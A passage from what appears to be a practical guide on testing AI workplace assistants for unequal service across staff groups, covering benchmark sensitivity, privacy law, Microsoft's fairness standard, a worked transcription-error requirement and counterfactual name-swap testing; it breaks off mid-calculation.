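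A more basic problem is that the scores depend heavily on how the tester lays out the question. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave BBQ and the difference-awareness questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran each of 22 layouts five times. The layouts differed only in how they presented the answer choices and whether the model gave its answer before or after its reasons. For a typical model and question set, the layout explained about 90% of the variation in DiffAware, and changing it moved some models from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

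So Marlow should not choose an assistant by its published score, but it can borrow the test's design. It could write 50 pairs of requests in which a stated fact should change the answer, such as the leave question from Pune and from Ohio, and 50 in which it should not, such as the code fix. An assistant that ignores every difference, or treats every difference as relevant, will fail one of the two sets.

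### Adapting to a user without guessing

Wang and colleagues' questions name the groups involved, so a model can do well on them without guessing anything about the user. In everyday use, an assistant might also guess who the user is and adapt its answers to that guess, which is a separate practice and much harder to defend.

In *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023) studied the short replies that messaging software suggests. They varied the names, words for parents, countries, features of African American English, and informal spelling in ordinary messages. They then collected replies from three systems, two of which were in use in messaging products at the time. Changing these details could make the replies warmer or colder, more formal, longer, or less coherent. Some replies made assumptions, such as "I'll ask my wife." Some messages got no suggestions, apparently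 because of filters meant to prevent offence. This happened for most of the 226 countries named in the test.

Lucy and colleagues also asked people which replies they would expect. Those who favoured adaptation mentioned social norms, cultural differences and wanting to accommodate how someone speaks. Others thought that there was one proper way to write, that adapting was unnecessary or too difficult for software, or that it would lead to false assumptions.

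There are good reasons for a tool to adapt its output to the user. A blind engineer who uses a screen reader may need a list instead of a complicated table. A Nigerian manager writing to Nigerian colleagues may not want the tool to replace every local expression with an American one. If the tool ignores such needs, these users have to adjust its output themselves, while the colleagues it was designed around do not.

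But an assistant that infers background from a name or phrasing will sometimes be wrong, and the user may never know why the answer was poor. For example, Priya, an engineer who was born and works in Ohio, might ask about maternity leave and get the Indian rules. A correct guess can also be unwelcome. A user called Fatima may be Muslim and still not want the assistant to add Eid greetings to a work email. She might also reasonably wonder what else the software had inferred about her.

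Marlow can ask for an assistant that adapts to users without inferring facts about them. The assistant should use facts that the user has stated or that the company has recorded for the purpose, such as the office where the user works. If it needs another fact, it should ask. Repeated questions would be a nuisance, especially for people whose circumstances are unusual, so users should be able to save and delete preferences. Wang and colleagues also mention the option of showing alternatives. Google Translate, for example, offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", in which the pronoun has no gender. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that deployers disclose how a system personalises its answers. Marlow will first have to get that information from its provider.

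### Choosing the groups

Anti-discrimination laws provide a starting list of groups, but not every group on it is relevant to every tool, and some relevant groups are missing. The choice of groups should start from what the tool could respond to. Transcription software responds to sound, so first language, regional accent and speech impairments matter most. A writing assistant responds to names, dialect and anything users mention about themselves. Search results depend on which offices keep written records, and in which language. Caste is unlikely to affect a transcript much, but it could affect a draft that describes a colleague, since many Indian surnames suggest caste.

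The usefulness of a category also depends on the country. "Black" is an important category in Ohio but almost useless in Lagos, where it describes nearly everyone in the office. The table gives a possible starting point for Marlow.

| Office | Groups to compare | A category that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio and Denver | Race, gender, age, disability, first language | "Non-native speaker", which combines very different accents |
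| Pune | First language, home region, caste, gender, disability | "Asian", which covers almost everyone |
| Lagos | Ethnic group, first language, religion, gender, disability | "Black", for the same reason |
| Recife | Race or colour as the Brazilian census defines it, home region, gender, disability | "Latino", an American category |
| Rotterdam (planned) | Migration background, first language, gender, disability | Nationality, since many people from migrant families are Dutch citizens |

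Staff in each office should correct this list before anyone uses it. They may name groups that head office would overlook, such as people who join meetings by phone. Published tests also need to be adapted to local conditions. Researchers have rebuilt the bias test BBQ for India, Korea, China and the Basque language. A direct translation of the American version would test for American stereotypes and could miss local ones.

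### People who belong to several groups

Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide a serious disparity. Suppose the assistant produces a usable draft 90% of the time for men in Pune and women in Lagos, but only 70% of the time for women in Pune and men in Lagos. If the four groups are the same size, the average is 80% for each gender and each office, so a report by gender or by office alone would show no difference.

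However, checking every combination is not practical. Four countries, two genders, three age bands, five first languages, and disabled or not disabled make 240 combinations, so Marlow's 2,000 staff would average about eight people per combination. If the true success rate is 80%, a sample of 300 people gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. For eight people, the margin is about 28 points, which is too wide for the result to be of much use.

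Collecting 100 drafts from each of the eight people would not solve this, because the 800 drafts would still represent only eight people. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with their 66 legal situations, so they estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole situations, each with all its rewordings, instead of counting every rewording as independent evidence. Marlow should resample people in the same way, keeping each person's drafts together.

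*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on combinations of race with gender and race with socioeconomic status. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. The study used 8,112 questions from BBQ. Half gave too little information to answer, so the correct response was "unknown", and the other half contained a clear answer.

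When the text did not contain the answer, five of the six models correctly answered "unknown" at least 99% of the time on questions about race and gender, and 82% to 91% of the time on questions about race and socioeconomic status. Llama 3 did so only 24% and 46% of the time, respectively. When the text did contain the answer, all six were less accurate on race and socioeconomic status than on race and gender, with 67% to 75% correct. They were also more accurate on the race and socioeconomic status questions when the correct answer matched a stereotype. GPT-4o, for example, was right 79% of the time when it did and 67% when the answer contradicted the stereotype.

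Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern for race and gender, where five models did better on answers that went against the stereotype. This result needs checking because, for all six models, the published accuracy on those questions is identical to a separate bias score, which looks like a copying error.

Their experience with group measures is perhaps more useful to an employer than the accuracy figures. One measure, statistical parity subgroup fairness, takes each group's gap from the overall rate of favourable answers, multiplies it by the group's share of the data, and reports the largest result. It stayed at 0.03 or below for every model, but the multiplication means a low score can hide a large gap for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of Marlow's staff and its rate of favourable answers is 30 points below the overall rate, its result is only 0.015.

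The other measure, differential fairness, is based on the ratio between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, whatever their size. On the race and socioeconomic questions with clear answers, it reached 1.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corresponds to a ratio of about three to one. But the ratio is infinite when one group has no favourable answers, as happened with five of the six models on the corresponding race and gender questions. Marlow would learn more from a table showing each group's size and its success rate with a margin of error.

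It should also choose in advance a few combinations that raise a specific concern. One might be women in Pune whose first language is Tamil, if staff report that transcripts of their speech often contain errors. Testers can produce as many written requests as they need for any combination, but to test speech they need actual speakers. Where there are only three or four, testers will learn more from interviewing them than from calculating a percentage.

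### Testing without knowing who the users are

Most employers do not know their workers' first languages, castes or disabilities, and many workers would rather not disclose them. Marlow can still test for differences in five ways, each with its own errors.

Voluntary self-report is the most direct method. The company asks staff to describe themselves and either say how well the assistant works or allow their answers to be linked to measurements of quality. People can report their first language more accurately than software can infer it. But those who fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and those the assistant serves worst may have stopped using it and so be missing from usage data. A survey should therefore include people who stopped using the assistant.

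Marlow could recruit a panel to avoid asking staff about themselves. It could pay 40 people with known backgrounds to read scripts, hold mock meetings and write emails. Testers would then have reliable information on identity and could set everyone the same task. But panel members may speak more carefully than tired engineers, and they will not know the names of Marlow's pumps. To reduce these problems, current staff could write the scripts, and the mock meetings should include interruptions and bad microphones.

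A tester can put different names into otherwise identical requests. This involves no real people but, as Lucy and colleagues point out, it shows only how a system responds to a feature of language. A name can also suggest gender, ethnicity, religion, age and class at once, so the tester may not know which one caused a difference in the responses.

The other use is to guess the groups of real users from their names. Wrong guesses tend to make gaps look smaller. If 20% of the people in each guessed group belong to the other one, and the true success rates are 90% and 80%, the measured rates will be 88% and 82%, so a 10-point gap will look like a 6-point gap. This calculation assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to how well the tool works. If women with unfamiliar names get the worst service and are also misclassified most often, the error in the measured gap could be larger.

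Language settings are already in the system and cost nothing to use. At Marlow, they would do little more than separate most of the Brazilian staff from everyone else, since the other offices mostly use the software in English. Some Brazilian staff may also have it set to English because the IT department installed it that way. Office location is a better guide, though it can't distinguish a Tamil speaker from a Punjabi speaker in Pune.

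Synthetic users are language models that a tester instructs to behave like a particular kind of person, such as a 60-year-old machinist. Testers can create any number of them cheaply, but Tang and colleagues note the risk that such simulations flatten the groups they represent. In their own experiment, two copies of the same model talked to each other. They gave one copy an identity and measured how often it gave up its position after a disagreement. Wherever the effect appeared on all three of their question sets, the identity made the model less likely to give up its position, most often when the identity was "Black" or "Older". If a synthetic older worker keeps rejecting the assistant's suggestions, Marlow may be learning how the model portrays older people. Synthetic users are useful for finding requests that nobody had thought to test, but their responses shouldn't be used as test results.

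### Privacy law on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits these choices for the planned Rotterdam office. It gives special protection to data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Disability usually counts as health data. Gender, age and first language are not on the list, but Marlow still needs a lawful reason to process them.

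These rules also apply to guesses about sensitive characteristics. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the European Court of Justice held that the special protection covers data that reveal such a characteristic indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses sexual orientation. A spreadsheet that assigns probable ethnic origins to staff by surname would very likely be covered, even if many of the guesses were wrong.

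Explicit consent can make the processing lawful, but European regulators doubt that employees can consent freely when their employer asks. Paid panel members from outside the company can refuse more easily. An anonymous survey avoids the problem if nobody can link an answer to a person, which is difficult to ensure in an office of 25.

The EU AI Act offers another route in *Article 4a*, an exception that allows both providers and deployers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, including in systems that are not high-risk. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk systems and which the Digital Omnibus deleted. Older analyses, such as *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), discuss the deleted version.

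The processing must be "strictly necessary". The Commission had proposed a looser test, but lawmakers restored the strict one, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had recommended this in January 2026, as the National Law Review reported. The possible bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Bias in transcripts that feed into performance reviews would probably meet this condition, but it is less clear whether bias that makes an email draft slightly worse would.

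Article 4a then sets six further conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
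- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing is awkward for a company that depends on a provider. Marlow could tell the provider that transcripts are worse for one group, but it could not send a file showing which employees belong to that group. It may not be able to send the file to its head office in Ohio either, if the Dutch office is a separate company. GDPR still applies alongside Article 4a, though it may change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a wider Commission package that includes amendments to GDPR.

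Brazil and Nigeria also give special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion and health. India's 2023 data protection act has no separate category for sensitive data, but a list of employees by caste could do great damage if it leaked. Marlow could sensibly apply the European safeguards everywhere.

In Rotterdam, the first of the six conditions determines the order of work. Marlow should start with invented requests that contain no staff data, then pay an outside panel to test speech, and finally run an anonymous survey. It should ask to use its employees' own sensitive data only if these steps leave an important question open.

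## Writing a requirement that a tool can pass or fail

A requirement that a tool can pass or fail has to specify a task, the groups to compare, a measure and a number. By contrast, a provider can keep a promise to "work to reduce bias" whatever its tool does, because any effort counts. The fullest public model for writing such testable requirements is probably version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard, in which Microsoft (2022) set rules for its own product teams. Although the standard came out five months before ChatGPT, its first fairness goal suits collaboration tools fairly well because it concerns quality of service rather than decisions.

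### Microsoft's quality-of-service goal

Goal F1, which has nine clauses, requires a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. It applies where service might differ between groups and Microsoft could fix the difference by building the system differently. The goal would therefore cover a speech model trained on too few Nigerian speakers, but not a slow internet connection in Lagos.

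Under F1.1, the team identifies the groups at risk of worse service, given what people will use the system for and where. It must consider combinations of characteristics, such as older women with a regional accent, as well as single ones. Microsoft recommends discussing the risks with members of those groups. F1.2 requires the team to check whether its data include these groups, and to collect more data if they don't. Marlow can't do this for a tool it buys, but it can ask the provider what the training data contain.

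F1.3 covers the test plan. The team writes down its measures, its test data and any components it will evaluate separately, in addition to the whole system.

Under F1.4, the team records for each measure the largest difference between groups that it will accept, and "any" minimum level that all groups must reach. That wording seems to make the maximum difference compulsory and the minimum level optional. Microsoft gives no figures for either, which is understandable in a rule for every product it makes, but a team that accepted a difference of 20 points would still comply.

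A requirement can limit the absolute or relative gap between groups, and the choice matters more as a tool improves. If two groups have error rates of 8% and 12%, the absolute gap is 4 percentage points and the second group's rate is 50% higher. If both rates fall by half, the absolute gap shrinks to 2 points, but the second group's rate is still 50% higher.

F1.5 requires the team to run the test. If a group's results fall below the floor or the gap between groups is too wide, F1.6 requires the team to reconsider the design, including the training data and the goal that training optimises. Microsoft acknowledges that improving results for one group may appear to reduce overall performance and that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs", and it tells teams to consult a lawyer.

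F1.7 lets the team record "justifiable factors" that explain a remaining shortfall, such as background noise in speech recognition. If Marlow's Lagos office has cheaper microphones than its Ohio office, noise may well explain why the Lagos transcripts are worse, but Marlow can buy better microphones. An employer should accept a factor as an excuse only if neither the employer nor the provider can change that factor at reasonable cost.

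Finally, the team records its results and decides how often to repeat the test (F1.8). It also tells customers which groups may fall below the floor, which gaps may exceed the maximum, and why (F1.9).

Microsoft calls the limits in F1.4 "Responsible Release Criteria", but none of the nine clauses forbids a team from releasing a product that fails to meet them. The team has to redesign, explain and publish instead. Marlow needs to add a rule for what happens when a tool fails.

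### Allocation and stereotyping

Goal F2 covers systems whose output directly affects who gets resources or opportunities in areas such as employment, finance, housing and healthcare. The steps are nearly the same as in F1, but the team compares the rates at which groups receive the resource or opportunity. The team sets a maximum difference between those rates but no minimum rate, presumably because there is no natural minimum share of promotions. At Marlow, F2 would suit an assistant that recommended people for promotion. It is less clear whether F2 would cover a meeting summary that a manager consults when choosing a project leader, since the summary affects the choice only indirectly.

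Goal F3 concerns output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. Teams must identify the groups at risk, plan and run an evaluation, reconsider the design and tell customers about the risks, but they don't have to set a numerical target. Microsoft notes that methods for reducing these harms are less advanced than methods for reducing differences in service or allocation.

A product can therefore complete every step of F3 without meeting any particular standard. Marlow could add a pass mark. For example, three trained staff from each office could read 200 drafts about colleagues in that office, and the tool would fail if at least two of the three readers found the same stereotype in more than two drafts. The pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary, but Marlow could use it to compare two products or two versions of one product.

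### What Microsoft publishes now

Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the new version has separate requirements for models, for the platforms developers build on, and for finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, and "scenario" requirements apply in particular cases, such as agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. A new chapter covers cases where Microsoft deploys another company's AI application.

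This structure should be easier to update than the 2022 version. But the report's account of the new Standard includes no fairness clauses, so customers can't tell from it whether product teams must still set a floor and a maximum gap. The 2022 text is still the more useful model for anyone writing a requirement.

Another check is whether Microsoft publishes the information that F1.9 describes. In February 2026 Microsoft replaced its transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an "application card". The card lists several measures, including relevance, accuracy and groundedness (whether the source material supports the answer), but gives no scores, overall or by group. It defines good performance as the application performing as users expect, because two people may disagree about how useful an output is. That definition is reasonable, but it makes knowing which users Microsoft had in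 mind even more important.

Microsoft (2026) is a little more specific in its transparency note for individual users, dated 10 November. It says Copilot performs best in English and that accents may affect how well it handles speech, but not which accents or by how much. Microsoft's *Application card* for the Cowork agent describes it as "optimized for English" and lists "hate and unfairness" among its safety evaluations, again without results. Microsoft also has a newer card for business customers, "Microsoft Copilot (for organizations)", which Marlow should check for the same information if it is considering Copilot.

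The figures may be missing because Microsoft found no gaps above its targets, in which case it would have nothing to report under F1.9. Microsoft may also have dropped the clause or never tested some groups. Marlow should therefore ask any provider which groups it tested as well as what gaps it found.

### Voluntary standards

Three voluntary standards cover similar ground, and none of them supplies a pass mark.

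NIST AI 600-1, a guide to generative AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in July 2024, comes closest to Marlow's needs. It lists harmful bias among twelve risks and suggests measuring both quality of service and allocation across demographic groups and subgroups, including through field tests with members of those groups. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework the guide belongs to, so a contract that relies on the guide should cite the 2024 version.

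ISO/IEC TS 12791, also from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias at each stage of a system's life, but it covers only classification and regression systems, which sort things into categories or predict a number. Marlow could use it if the assistant labelled messages "urgent", but it would be little help with an email draft.

Under IEEE 7003, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, an organisation keeps a "bias profile", which is a running record of whom the system may affect, how well the data represent them, what risks the organisation has found and how it will watch for changes. The profile would help Marlow explain its choices later, but a tool could have an excellent bias profile and still produce poor results.

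A certificate does not prove that a tool meets a fairness requirement either. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company's certification under another standard, ISO 42001, covers Microsoft 365 Copilot. That standard covers how an organisation manages AI and does not require transcripts to be equally accurate for speakers in Ohio and Lagos.

### A requirement for Marlow's transcripts

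Marlow's first requirement concerns meeting transcripts. It uses word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. A lower rate is better, so the performance floor is a maximum error rate.

Marlow sets that limit at 12%. A person speaks about 1,000 words in seven minutes, so the limit allows roughly 120 mistakes in that time. Many will be harmless, such as "a" for "the". To choose the figure, Marlow could give staff transcripts with different error rates and find the rate at which they start to misstate who agreed to do what. The maximum gap is 3 percentage points. The full requirement might read as follows.

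1. This requirement covers transcripts of weekly project meetings held in English by staff in the United States, Pune and Lagos. Marlow will set separate limits for meetings in Portuguese, and for Brazilian staff speaking English, before it switches on transcripts in Recife.
2. Marlow compares three groups: speakers from the American offices, from Pune and from Lagos. It also reports results by gender and first language within each group, without a pass mark, wherever at least 20 speakers took part.
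3. At least 40 paid speakers per group hold mock meetings based on material that Marlow's engineers have written. All groups do the same tasks with the same equipment.
4. Marlow calculates a word error rate for each speaker and averages the rates within each group.
5. No group's word error rate may exceed 12%.
6. The highest group rate may not exceed the lowest by more than 3 percentage points.
7. When the provider changes the software, Marlow runs the earlier recordings through the new version. No group's rate may rise by more than half a point.
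8. If a limit in clause 5 or 6 lies within the 95% margin of error, Marlow tests 100 speakers per group. The measured figure then decides.
9. The head of operations may grant an exception for up to six months, and must give the reason in writing. Noise and poor equipment do not count as reasons if Marlow can correct them.
10. If the tool fails, nobody may use its transcripts, or summaries based on them, to assess staff.
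11. Marlow gives all staff the results for each group, including failures and exceptions.

Clauses 1 to 6, 9 and 11 roughly follow Microsoft's steps. The other clauses cover matters that goal F1 leaves open, such as what to do when a result is too close to call.

Suppose the first test gives error rates of 8% for the American offices, 10% for Pune and 14% for Lagos. The Lagos rate exceeds the 12% limit by 2 percentage points. The gap between Lagos and the American offices is 6 points, twice the maximum allowed, so the tool fails both limits.

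The failure is unlikely to be due to chance. If speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, testing 40 speakers per group gives a margin of error of about 1.6 points for each group's rate and 2.2 points for the difference between two groups. The true rate for Lagos is then probably between 12.4% and 15.6%, and the true gap between 3.8 and 8.2 points. With ten speakers per group, neither result would be conclusive.

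The three rates average 9.8% when weighted by the number of staff in each place. This is well within the limit, so a test of the average alone would have missed the problem.

Comparing more groups also widens the gap that chance alone can produce. If the tool served every group equally well, the best and worst of three groups with 40 speakers each would still differ by about 1.3 points. With ten groups of that size, the difference would be about 2.4 points, which is most of the permitted gap. Clause 2 therefore sets a pass mark for only three groups, and results for the finer divisions are reported separately.

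### Why one limit is not enough

The table applies both limits to the test results and to five other possible outcomes.

| Outcome | American offices | Pune | Lagos | 12% floor | 3-point maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 8% | 10% | 14% | Fail | Fail (6 points) |
| Lagos improves slightly | 8% | 10% | 12% | Pass | Fail (4 points) |
| Poor for everyone | 28% | 29% | 30% | Fail | Pass (2 points) |
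| The two better groups get worse | 11% | 12% | 14% | Fail | Pass (3 points) |
| Lagos improves slightly, American offices get worse | 9% | 10% | 12% | Pass | Pass (3 points) |
| Lagos improves more | 8% | 10% | 11% | Pass | Pass (3 points) |

If Marlow set only a floor, it would have to accept the second outcome, and even a tool with error rates of 1%, 2% and 12%. Staff in Lagos would have usable transcripts but would spend much more time correcting them than their American colleagues would. If Marlow set only a maximum gap, it would have to accept the third outcome, in which nobody has a usable transcript.

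In the fourth outcome, the gap has closed because the two groups that had better transcripts now get worse ones, while Lagos has gained nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to treating equality as the only goal. A provider could narrow the gap this way unintentionally by replacing a speech model specialised in American English with a cheaper general one.

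The fourth outcome fails the floor, but the fifth passes it. In the fifth, the American error rate has risen from 8% to 9%, and the gap is within the maximum only because of that rise. Clause 7 covers this case by comparing each group with its own earlier result. Using the same recordings removes most of the chance variation between speakers, so Marlow can detect a change of half a point.

Clause 7 could also block a good change. If a new version cut the Lagos rate from 14% to 9% but raised the American rate from 8% to 8.8%, most people would probably accept it. The head of operations could grant an exception and give that reason.

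The two limits would also need revising as the software improves. A tool with error rates of 1% in Ohio and 4% in Lagos would pass easily, although staff in Lagos would get errors four times as often. Marlow might then add a relative limit or lower both limits.

### Why a general-purpose model cannot be fair everywhere

Marlow's requirement covers one kind of meeting in three places. Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair in general, which would make a simpler requirement, that the underlying model be fair, impossible to meet. Earlier research had shown that several measures of group fairness can't all be satisfied at once in realistic conditions. Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a general-purpose model can't satisfy even one.

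As part of their argument, they cite a 2021 result by Lechner and colleagues that no non-trivial model can be fair across all the populations to which people might apply it. Developers can usually check a conventional system against one local population, such as the defendants in a particular court district. A language model has no such target population, because people everywhere use it and its training text is not a list of individuals with known characteristics.

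Marlow could face a small version of this problem. Suppose the tool gets 7% of everyday words and 10% of technical terms wrong for American speakers, and 8% and 30% for Lagos speakers. In a project meeting where one word in ten is technical, the overall error rates are 7.3% for American speakers and 10.2% for Lagos speakers, so the tool passes with a gap of 2.9 points. In a design review where four words in ten are technical, the rates are 8.2% and 16.8%, and it fails both limits. Clause 1 therefore has to name the type of meeting.

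Different uses also call for different treatment of the same characteristic. A bank may want a model to ignore gender when it assesses a loan, but a doctor may need the model to consider sex or pregnancy. Anthis and colleagues argue that removing every sensitive characteristic from a model would leave it with too little information to be useful. The alternative is to change how the model handles a characteristic in one task without affecting other tasks, which they say current methods can't do reliably. Each combination of population, task and characteristic may need its own measure, and there are soon more combinations than anyone could test.

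This argument is strong against a provider that advertises a "fair model" without saying for whom or for what. It is weaker against Marlow's requirement, which specifies the people, the task and the measure. Anthis and colleagues also leave open how far a model can partly satisfy a fairness measure in practice, and a floor and a maximum gap require only partial satisfaction, not equal error rates.

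### Why fair components can make an unfair system

Marlow cannot avoid the problem just by testing each component in its proper context, because a system built from fair components can still be unfair. Anthis and colleagues credit this principle chiefly to Dwork and Ilvento (2019).

Transcription software and a summarizing model can each be fair on their own but produce unfair summaries together. Suppose the transcription software improves until its error rates are 8% for American speakers and 11% for Lagos speakers, which is within both limits. A second model then writes the summary. In tests on perfect transcripts, it includes remarks from both groups equally often, and speakers' names don't affect which remarks it includes. However, it tends to leave out remarks that contain transcription errors, because it can't interpret them.

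If errors fall independently on each word, a 20-word remark has a 19% chance (0.92^20) of reaching the second model without a mistake when the speaker is American, and a 10% chance (0.89^20) when the speaker is from Lagos. A 3-point difference in accuracy per word therefore makes the American's remark nearly twice as likely to arrive without a mistake. Real errors tend to cluster and many are harmless, so the actual ratio would differ, but the summary could still be seriously unequal even though both components passed.

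The remedy is to test the final output as well, which is why Microsoft's F1.3 covers the whole system in addition to its components. Marlow needs a second requirement that covers summaries. The panel's mock meetings could include a fixed number of decisions and objections from each group, and Marlow could count how many appear in the summary. The component tests would still help Marlow find out whether the speech model or the summary model caused a failure.

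Anthis and colleagues also see some promise in composition, in which a provider could add a model to check another model's output against the fairness needs of a particular task. They warn that the checking model might have blind spots of its own and make matters worse. For instance, a checker trained mostly on data from American workplaces might approve a summary that an engineer in Lagos would find insulting.

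### Requiring a process instead of a result

Raman and colleagues also start from the problem that fairness depends on context and a general-purpose model is used in many. They conclude that nobody can say in advance what a fair outcome would be for such a model, so they prescribe what providers and deployers should find out and disclose, rather than setting limits such as a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates.

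They think providers should study how development decisions affect fairness later on. A provider can't rely on removing bias at the start, because researchers don't yet understand well which biases survive when another company adapts a model. Removing bias could also make the model less useful. For example, researchers have used language models to find old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying homes, and a model trained to avoid all racist language might be unable to do this work. Providers that can't afford to study the effects of their development decisions should disclose enough for outsiders to do so.

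Providers should also disclose which companies use their models and for what. Investigators could then check whether a single model is the cause when several products treat the same group badly. Without this information, the model's maker and the product's maker can each blame the other.

Deployers are closer to the users, so Raman and colleagues give them different duties. Besides explaining personalisation, deployers should disclose what people use the system for and which social groups those people belong to. This information need not be fully public. For example, group data could go only to auditors and government agencies. Deployers should also evaluate the system before and after release, with both real and artificial data, and let outsiders as well as their own staff test it. Marlow's mock meetings are a test with artificial data before release. Complaints from staff after release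 might reveal problems that no script anticipated.

These proposals answer part of the argument from Anthis and colleagues. A provider can do the research and disclosure without knowing every future use of its model, so these duties are feasible even though a general guarantee of fairness is not. The proposals also help with composition, because disclosure along the supply chain makes an unfair result easier to trace to its source, though it does not prevent one. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that gathering information does not guarantee accountability.

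They also give up more than an employer needs to. It makes sense not to set a numerical limit for a model whose uses are unknown, but Marlow knows its offices, its meetings and roughly how many errors its staff can tolerate. If it required only a process, a provider could publish every document, run every evaluation and still supply transcripts with a 14% error rate for Lagos. Marlow should require both process duties, which would give it the information to design a good test, and numerical limits, which would let it reject a tool that exceeds them.

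The division of duties also needs adapting to Marlow's position. Raman and colleagues count a company that builds a model into a workplace product as a deployer, and give Microsoft's Copilot as an example. Marlow is one step further down the supply chain because it buys the finished product. The product's maker knows how the assistant personalises its answers and which models it uses, so Marlow's contract should oblige the maker to disclose this, name the groups it has tested, and give notice before it changes a model. Marlow knows who its staff are and what they use the assistant for, so it would choose the groups and write the test meetings.

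## Testing whether answers change with the user's identity

Marlow can score a transcript against the words people spoke, but an email has no correct version, so Marlow can compare drafts with one another instead. In a counterfactual test, a tester sends the same request several times, changing only a sign of the user's identity, such as the name, and checks whether the answers differ.

Social scientists used this method on people long before anyone tried it on chatbots. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs, and applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. Eloundou and colleagues adapted the method to open-ended ChatGPT requests, and the fairness test OpenAI published in 2026 is based on their study.

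### Running the test

The tester first collects real requests from staff. Marlow might gather 1,000 from volunteers, remove private details and sort them into narrow tasks such as "ask for a raise" or "explain a delay". A broad category such as "advice" can hide a problem that affects only one kind of request. Marlow should leave out requests where the right answer depends on who is asking, such as questions about parental leave.

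The tester then attaches an identity to each request, usually by adding a name. A name is an imperfect sign of a person's background, and any one name may have unusual associations, so the tester should use several names for each group.

The assistant should receive the name in the same way as it would in ordinary use. ChatGPT can take it from its memory of earlier chats or from "custom instructions", a short profile that the user writes. Eloundou and colleagues tested both with GPT-4o mini and found that the rate of harmful stereotypes was roughly twice as high with memory, although much the same tasks had the highest rates either way. Marlow therefore needs to know what its assistant reads from a user's account, which is a practical reason to ask for the disclosure of personalisation that Raman and colleagues recommend.

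Testers need to collect several answers for each name, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested teaching projects and sometimes engineering projects, in proportions that differed between two user names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the proportions became the same for both names. A single pair of answers or a single wording of a request is therefore very weak evidence of whether answers change with the user's name.

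The method covers only the first answer in a conversation. If that answer changes, a real user might reply differently, so the tester can't replay the rest of the conversation. The test will therefore miss cases where Ngozi needs three rounds of corrections to get a usable email and a colleague in Ohio needs one.

People can compare a few hundred pairs of answers, but larger tests usually rely on a language-model grader, a model that scores or compares another model's output. Testers should not tell the grader which answer went to whom. When OpenAI's researchers told their grader, GPT-4o, which group received each answer, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and it often did so again after they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked the grader which answer, if either, would be the stereotypical one to give a woman and which to give a man. They also presented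 every pair in both orders, in case the order affected the result.

The last step is a subtraction. If a woman gets teaching projects and a man gets engineering projects, the pair counts as a stereotype. If the man gets the teaching projects, it counts as a reverse stereotype. Random variation produces both kinds equally often, so the tester subtracts one from the other:

net rate = (stereotyped pairs − reverse-stereotyped pairs) ÷ all pairs

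### Telling a difference from chance

Suppose Marlow compares 1,000 pairs of drafts, each pair for a different request. In 30 pairs, the woman's draft is stereotypically timid compared with the man's, for example because it apologises for asking for a raise. In 22 pairs, the man's draft is the timid one. The net rate is (30 − 22) ÷ 1,000, or 0.8%.

A paired test uses only the 52 pairs that show a difference, because the other 948 show none. If names had no effect, each of the 52 would be equally likely to go either way, so the expected split is 26 to 26. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 22 about one time in three. The 95% confidence interval for the net rate runs from about −0.6% to 2.2%.

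Marlow therefore can't conclude that the assistant treats women's names differently. A true net rate of 2% would also be consistent with the result, so Marlow can't rule out a difference either. It would need about 6,400 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true net rate of 0.8%.

If Marlow requires "no statistically significant difference", a provider can pass by running a small test, because small tests rarely find anything significant. Marlow could instead require the whole 95% interval to lie between −2% and 2%. The example would fail, because its interval extends to 2.2%. With 2,000 pairs and the same amount of random variation, the margin of error would be 1 point, and a tool with no true difference would pass about 95% of the time.

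Some comparisons can't use pairs at all. If Marlow wants to know how often real requests from Ohio and Lagos produce an unusable draft, the requests will differ as well as the people. Suppose the true failure rates are 10% and 12%. The usual formula for the number of cases per group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, is:

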